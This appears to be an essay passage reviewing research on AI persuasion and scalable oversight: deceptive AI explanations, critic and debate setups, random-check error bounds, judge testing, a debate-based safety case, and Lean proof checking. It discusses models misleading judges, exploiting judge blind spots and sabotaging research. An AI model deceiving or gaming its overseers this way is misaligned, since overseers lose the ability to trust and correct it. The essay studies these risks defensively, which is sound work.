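Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, sees this kind of research as good news for human rationality, because if models change minds with evidence and argument, then people are responding to reasons. That is a fair reply to the fear that chatbots will manipulate people with psychological tricks. But people who respond sensibly to the evidence in front of them can still reach a false conclusion if some of that evidence is invented and they can't tell which.

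Other results suggest that models don't need manipulative tactics to persuade people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro try to influence people in Britain, the United States and India. One version was instructed to use tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another had the same hidden goal but was supposed to avoid deception. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8% of the second's, yet both changed people's views about equally. The first version had an advantage on some questions about money and health.

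Models have also been more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI shifted people's views on policy 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters chose the topics and were paid to prepare for an average of eight hours. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

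### When the explanation is false

An explanation can mislead people even without a conversation. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 1,192 people a series of true and false news headlines or trivia statements. An AI system built on GPT-3, a much older model, labelled each one true or false, sometimes with a reason. Half of the labels were wrong.

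On a five-point scale, labeling false headlines as true raised belief in them by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. Labeling true headlines as false lowered belief in them by 1.72 points, and adding a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotion may be responsible, but people's first ratings may also have been close to the truth already, leaving more room to move away from it than toward it.

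People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation. They were less likely to believe an explanation if its reasons didn't support its conclusion. This skepticism protects them only against badly constructed arguments, because a logically valid argument can start from an invented fact.

The researchers screened the explanations for quality and checked whether they were true, but they missed at least one mistake. An aircraft's black box is bright orange, but they list the statement that it is black as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive. The results for news headlines don't depend on this example.

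### What the judges could not do

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers, and none of the studies tested professionals judging claims in their own field. Jones and colleagues' results give some reason to expect experts to do better, since people who were right and confident were harder to mislead. But an expert supervising a more capable AI system will often have to judge claims they are unsure about, and the advantage of truth nearly disappeared when participants were unsure.

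The stakes were also low. Liu and colleagues paid for right answers, and Akbulut and colleagues let people risk a bonus of about a dollar on an investment plan. People who had talked to Gemini were more likely to risk it than people who had read static cards. Neither task is much like approving a medical treatment or a safety plan. People may be more careful when their reputation is at stake. In Costello and colleagues' last experiment, the share of participants who would publicly post in support of a conspiracy theory fell by 24 points after a model argued against it. After Claude, Gemini or Grok promoted one, that share rose by less than nine points, a change that could be due to chance, even though private belief had risen a great deal.

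Judges had little time and no way to check what they were told. The conversations in Jones and colleagues' first experiment lasted an average of 1.2 minutes, and the researchers excluded anyone who admitted to looking things up. Liu and colleagues banned web searches. A supervisor with more time and access to sources might reject many of the claims these people accepted. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes work at Penn State University in which tools for checking a chatbot's statements made users more sceptical.

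Warnings can help too. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an AI agent that tried to push people towards a negative belief. People who saw notices pointing out its manipulative tactics during the conversation shifted their beliefs by an average of 3.3 points, compared with 15.3 for people who saw no notices. But an honest adviser who appealed to a real danger might set off the same notice, which could lead people to reject true claims as well.

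Also, no one argued back while the judge was deciding. The closest thing to an opponent in these experiments was the correction that Costello and colleagues gave afterwards, which more than reversed the harm. But the researchers had told participants that the first AI had misled them. In a debate, the judge has to work out which AI system is lying, so an opponent might undo less of the harm than this correction did.

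## What would make a judge's acceptance good evidence?

Most people in the persuasion experiments could not check what the model told them. Their acceptance would have been better evidence if something had made false claims, but not true ones, harder to accept. Researchers have studied several ways to do this, and each protects against only some kinds of error.

### Checking what the speaker says

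Suppose an AI system writes a program that sorts lists of names, and a second system, the critic, tells the judge that the program is faulty. If the critic says only that it has tested the program thoroughly, the judge has just the critic's word, and a verdict based on it can't be more reliable than the critic. But if the critic says that the program loses a name whenever two people share one, the judge can run the program on a list with a repeated name, and the result won't depend on the critic's honesty.

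Elasky and colleagues compared AI judges with and without a critic's help. A stronger model solved each problem and defended its solution, and a weaker model, which could see the whole problem, judged whether the solution was correct. In the debates, the critic was a copy of the stronger model that said whether it agreed with the solution and why. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles about patterns in grids.

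The judge's score in this table gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge had worked through the problem itself, based on a review of transcripts in which it reached the right verdict.

| Stronger model and judge | Change in the judge's score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
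| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (programming) | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (programming) | +1.4 points (within chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (programming) | −0.2 points (within chance) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that improved, the false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. If a judge accepted 90% of correct solutions and 30% of incorrect ones, lowering the second rate by nine points would raise the likelihood ratio from 3 to about 4.3. The size of the improvement depended partly on the wording of the instructions. With simpler instructions, the first pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14.

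In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Every model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the critics that didn't help, so that advantage alone wasn't enough to make a critic helpful.

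We can't tell from the experiment whether the critic's ability or the judge's checking mattered more, because both were missing in the same two pairs. With a critic's help, the successful judges scored within three points of the critic, so a judge who copied a good critic would have done about as well. Checking matters more when the critic has learned to mislead, as Google DeepMind's did during debate training. A judge who copied that critic would reject correct solutions whenever it criticized them.

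Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Judges who also read the rebuttals reached the same verdict as those who didn't in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming tasks, adding a second adviser who defended a solution didn't help the way a critic did. A developer who only needs a verdict could therefore ask for only one independent criticism, but Elasky and colleagues didn't test whether rebuttals help when the verdicts are used to train a model.

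Even a judge who can check every objection a critic raises can't check that there are no others. When a capable critic reports that it found nothing wrong, the judge has to trust that it looked hard and had no reason to keep quiet. Many objections are also harder to check than a bug in a program. For example, a critic might say that an experiment will give misleading results because the patients who volunteer will be unusually healthy, and the judge may have no way to find out in advance whether that's true.

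A judge who can't check a claim may rely on how good the argument for it seems. An earlier study by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, gives a reason not to. Four models took sides on 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, then argued for both sides in debates. They persuaded an AI judge more often when they defended the side they had originally taken. But when another AI model compared their arguments without being told which side each model had originally taken, it judged the arguments for the opposite side clearer and more relevant.

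Carro and colleagues see the models' greater success when arguing their own side as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the questions had no agreed answers, and the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions. It usually chose the same side of a question whichever models were arguing. Also, when the debaters read a description of a judge whose values conflicted with theirs, they often abandoned their own opinions and chose to defend the side that judge would like.

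### Knowing how often a false claim would pass

A judge who checks a few details and finds them correct still needs to know how likely a false claim was to pass those checks. Zhang and colleagues calculate this for a person who questions an AI system about a fixed claim and rejects it as soon as one check fails. Their calculation needs three numbers:

- **q**, the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly
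- **c**, the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly
- **a**, the lowest chance that an honest AI system gives the person what they need for the check

After n checks, these numbers limit both kinds of error:

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (a × c)ⁿ

The calculation is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that whenever the person makes a mistake, a false claim passes and a true one fails.

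Suppose an AI system has multiplied two matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying them again takes a long time, but a person can check the answer faster. The person picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies it by one matrix and then by the other, and compares the result with the list multiplied by the AI's answer. If the AI's answer is wrong, the two results will differ at least half the time. The AI can't prepare for the test because it answers before the person picks the list.

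Zhang and colleagues assume that the person and the AI each do their part correctly about 99% of the time, and that the person has a fixed amount of effort to divide among the checks. They want to accept at most 5% of wrong answers and at least 90% of right ones.

| Number of checks | Wrong answers accepted, at most | Right answers accepted, at least | Likelihood ratio, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
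| 1 | 50% | 98% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 13% | 95% | 7.4 |
| 4 | 6.5% | 93% | 14 |
| 5 | 3.3% | 91% | 28 |
| 6 | 1.7% | 87% | 51 |

Five is the only number of checks that meets both targets. A sixth check gives a right answer another chance to fail and leaves the person less effort to spend on each check. A likelihood ratio of 28 would raise a claim's probability from 50% to about 97%, but a claim that started at 5% would only reach about 60%.

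A person who multiplied the matrices in full without making mistakes would catch every wrong answer. But Zhang and colleagues assume the person would make a mistake about 6% of the time, so the full calculation misses the 5% target that five small checks meet. If they had assumed that people find the full calculation somewhat easier, it would have met both targets too.

Small checks are much less useful when a false claim has only one weak point. Suppose an AI system says that a conference schedule has no clashes, but the schedule breaks one of its 100 requirements. A random check has a 1% chance of landing on the broken requirement. If a person carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, the schedule would have to pass 332 random checks to reduce the chance of wrongly accepting it to at most 5%. Going through all 100 requirements once would be quicker. Finding the error with random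 checks would be even harder in an obfuscated argument with one wrong step in 1,000.

Random checks work better when a result can be wrong only if many of its parts are wrong, as in the tasks that Chen and colleagues study. Suppose a result stays correct even if 5% of the judgements behind it are wrong. If the rest of the work is correct, a false result must contain errors in more than 5% of the judgements, and the chance that 59 random checks find none of these errors is less than 5%. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people. But their method treats human judgement as the standard of correctness, so it can't detect a mistake that people share.

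The limits in Zhang and colleagues' method must hold whatever the AI system does. Suppose people carry out a check correctly 99% of the time on average. If an AI system gave them accurate records in a confusing order, their success rate might fall to 80%. So an average from an ordinary trial isn't enough to show that the limits hold. Zhang and colleagues haven't yet tested the method with people.

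Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, try to spare weak judges from settling disputes. Two AI advisers who disagree look for the point on which their disagreement depends, and each can switch to the other's answer. The researchers tested this on 620 difficult questions where exactly one adviser started out right. Weak AI judges were right 62.1% of the time after these discussions and 49.2% after debates in which the advisers had to keep defending their first answers.

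The judges contributed very little to that accuracy. The advisers reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, then adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Because it accepted their shared mistakes too, its acceptance added almost no evidence beyond their agreement. Across the two pairs of advisers tested, the better adviser's first answers were right 64.6% of the time on average, slightly more often than the judges' answers after the discussions. With one pair, however, the judges did slightly better than the better adviser (67.6% against 64.9%).

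Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally follow their instructions and reason reliably. If they do, their agreement can be useful evidence. But if both advisers had learned to win approval, they could agree on a false answer, and a judge who relies on their agreement would accept it. In a separate comparison, stronger judges did slightly better with debate, perhaps because they could assess the conflicting arguments themselves.

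### Testing the judge on known answers

Developers can estimate a false acceptance rate by giving the judge claims that they know to be false. Suppose the judge rejects all 300 of them. The rate isn't necessarily zero, because a judge who accepts 1% of false claims would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting all 300:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

The developers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when a judge makes no mistakes, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of false claims tested. With 30 claims it would be about 10%, and with 3,000 about 0.1%. If the judge accepted one of the 300, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

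If this judge also accepts 80% of true claims, the likelihood ratio is at least 80, enough to raise a claim's probability from 5% to about 81%. Raising it from 5% to 95% requires a likelihood ratio of 361. To show that a judge meets that standard, developers would need to test the judge on about 1,080 false claims and find that the judge accepts none of them, even if the judge accepts every true claim.

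The 1% limit applies only to claims like those in the test. Suppose one false claim in 500 contains a trick that always fools this judge. A random sample of 300 false claims has a 55% chance of containing no such trick, so the judge could easily reject all 300. If the model then learns during training to use the trick for every false claim it makes, the judge will accept them all.

Developers could repeat the test with false claims from the trained model, or from another model trained to fool the judge. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained than before, so a test before training would have made them look more reliable than they were afterwards.

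The difficulty of the questions can matter just as much. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers and decided whether to accept them. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science, and the harder Humanity's Last Exam. This table counts an answer as accepted only if Sonnet never changed it.

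| Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) | 4.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) | 0.8 |

A developer who had tested Haiku only on GPQA Diamond would have treated its acceptance as fairly good evidence. On the harder questions, its acceptance was no sign that an answer was right, possibly because Haiku didn't know enough to challenge the parts that mattered.

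Zhang and colleagues also gave Sonnet the right answers to the GPQA questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers, and 18 of 198 when they also told Sonnet that it was facing a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence. These rates are low, but Zhang and colleagues tried only two sets of instructions and did not train Sonnet against Haiku.

Elasky and colleagues recommend a similar test before anyone uses a critic to help set rewards. Developers should find out whether, on the kind of question they care about, the critic is better than the judge and the judge checks what the critic says. The answer key also needs checking. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on a well-known set of programming problems, they found from the transcripts that some of the official tests didn't match the instructions.

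Researchers can't check a judge's verdicts against known answers when nobody can answer the questions yet. They can test non-experts on questions that experts have already answered, and hope that a judge who copes with that gap in knowledge will cope with a similar gap between experts and a more capable AI system. Such tests can reveal an unreliable judge, but a good result gives only indirect support for the judge's verdicts on questions that no expert can answer.

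### Where a safety argument depends on judges

Even a reliable verdict is only one part of the argument that an AI system is safe to use. The whole argument, together with its evidence, is called a safety case. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues outline one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* for a hypothetical AI agent that does research for the company that built it. The agent works in an isolated data centre, for example for 12 hours at a time, and then sends back a paper. The company mainly worries that the agent will sabotage the research with false results, so it uses debate to train the agent to give correct answers.

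| Claim in the safety case | What it needs from human judgement |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can | Little directly, although better play helps only if the judge rewards the right things |
| An agent that debates this well gives wrong answers only rarely | Judges whose mistakes are few and hard to exploit |
| The agent stays this accurate while the company uses it | The same judges, because debate training continues during use |
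| A few wrong answers can't cause serious harm | Readers and judges whom the agent can't reliably mislead |

The second claim depends most on judges. Nobody can check all of the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each one. They argue that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that those answers are nearly always true.

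That second step could fail even if every judge did well. A researcher may know from long experience that an experiment won't work but be unable to break that knowledge down into an argument. A false claim might also survive if the debater uses a word in two senses and each judge sees only one part of the argument. Like prover-estimator debate, the step also requires arguments to be stable, and Buhl and colleagues leave a blank where the evidence for this should go.

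The safety case also needs a limit on people's systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training. In mathematics, the company could compare people's verdicts with known answers, but a good result there might not carry over to other subjects. Elsewhere, it could only look for biases it already knew about. Nobody has worked out how small the remaining error would have to be.

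An AI model trained to predict people's verdicts would do most of the judging, so the company also needs evidence that its predictions are accurate. The model might deliberately predict the wrong verdicts, perhaps to help the agent. Tests could show that a weak model isn't capable of this, but the same argument might not work for a more capable one.

A mistake about the judges would also affect the fourth claim. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each session, and successful sabotage would take at least 50 bad ones. If judges catch enough errors to keep the rate of bad actions at 1%, the agent can take only about 10 bad ones. If the judges have a blind spot that the company's tests missed, and the true rate is 6%, the agent can take about 60. The company would also put each paper through several debates and use it only if it passed every time, but this would help little if the same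 blind spot affected every debate.

Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts to get, and they conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. They suggest combining it with separate evidence, such as tests of the agent's behaviour or studies of its internal workings. Evidence that doesn't depend on the same judges could reveal a problem those judges missed.

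*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a broader criticism of safety cases for AI alignment. Engineers in other safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, but alignment safety cases have mostly tried to justify a system after its developers have built it. Somebody also has to judge the safety case, and if a company that wants to release a system writes it, a regulator who finds it convincing is in much the same position as the buyer listening to the clever arguer.

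### When a computer checks the proof

In mathematics, a computer can check proofs. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write proofs, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. The check doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof is, so an AI system gains nothing by making a wrong step sound plausible. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes how this allows mathematicians to trust AI-generated proofs and to work with people they have never met.

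On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed the result with computer checks. These checks didn't require anyone to decide whether Claude was honest or whether its explanation was convincing.

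People still had to decide whether the formal statement at the end of the proof was the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another, is zero only for negative even integers and numbers whose real part is exactly 1/2. Writing this in Lean takes only a few lines, but they rely on a definition of the zeta function, and that definition could be wrong.

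For some numbers, the zeta function is an infinite sum:

1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

For other numbers, such as 1/4, this sum has no finite value, and mathematicians define the function differently. Lean's main library, Mathlib, gives a sum like this the value zero by convention. If someone defined the zeta function using only the sum, the function would be zero at 1/4, and Lean would accept a proof that the "Riemann hypothesis" is false. Every step would be correct, but the proof would be about a different function from the one in the real hypothesis.

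There are ways to make this kind of mistake unlikely. Loeffler and Stoll published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before the proof appeared, so they can't have adapted it to suit the proof. They also used their definitions to prove a well-known theorem about prime numbers, and that proof would probably have failed if the definitions had been badly wrong. This is another test with a known answer, but it tests the definitions rather than the judge.

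A reader must also check that the proof doesn't assume what it is supposed to show. Lean can list a proof's assumptions, but a person has to decide whether they are acceptable. For the Riemann hypothesis, people can therefore concentrate on a short statement and the definitions behind it, which many mathematicians understand, and let the computer check the 17 million lines.

Most claims that supervisors care about have no agreed formal statement, and those that do may be harder to state correctly than mathematical claims. A company could ask an AI system to prove that its payment software never charges a customer twice for the same order. Lean could check the proof, but someone would still have to check whether the formal definition of "the same order" covers orders that a customer cancels and then places again.
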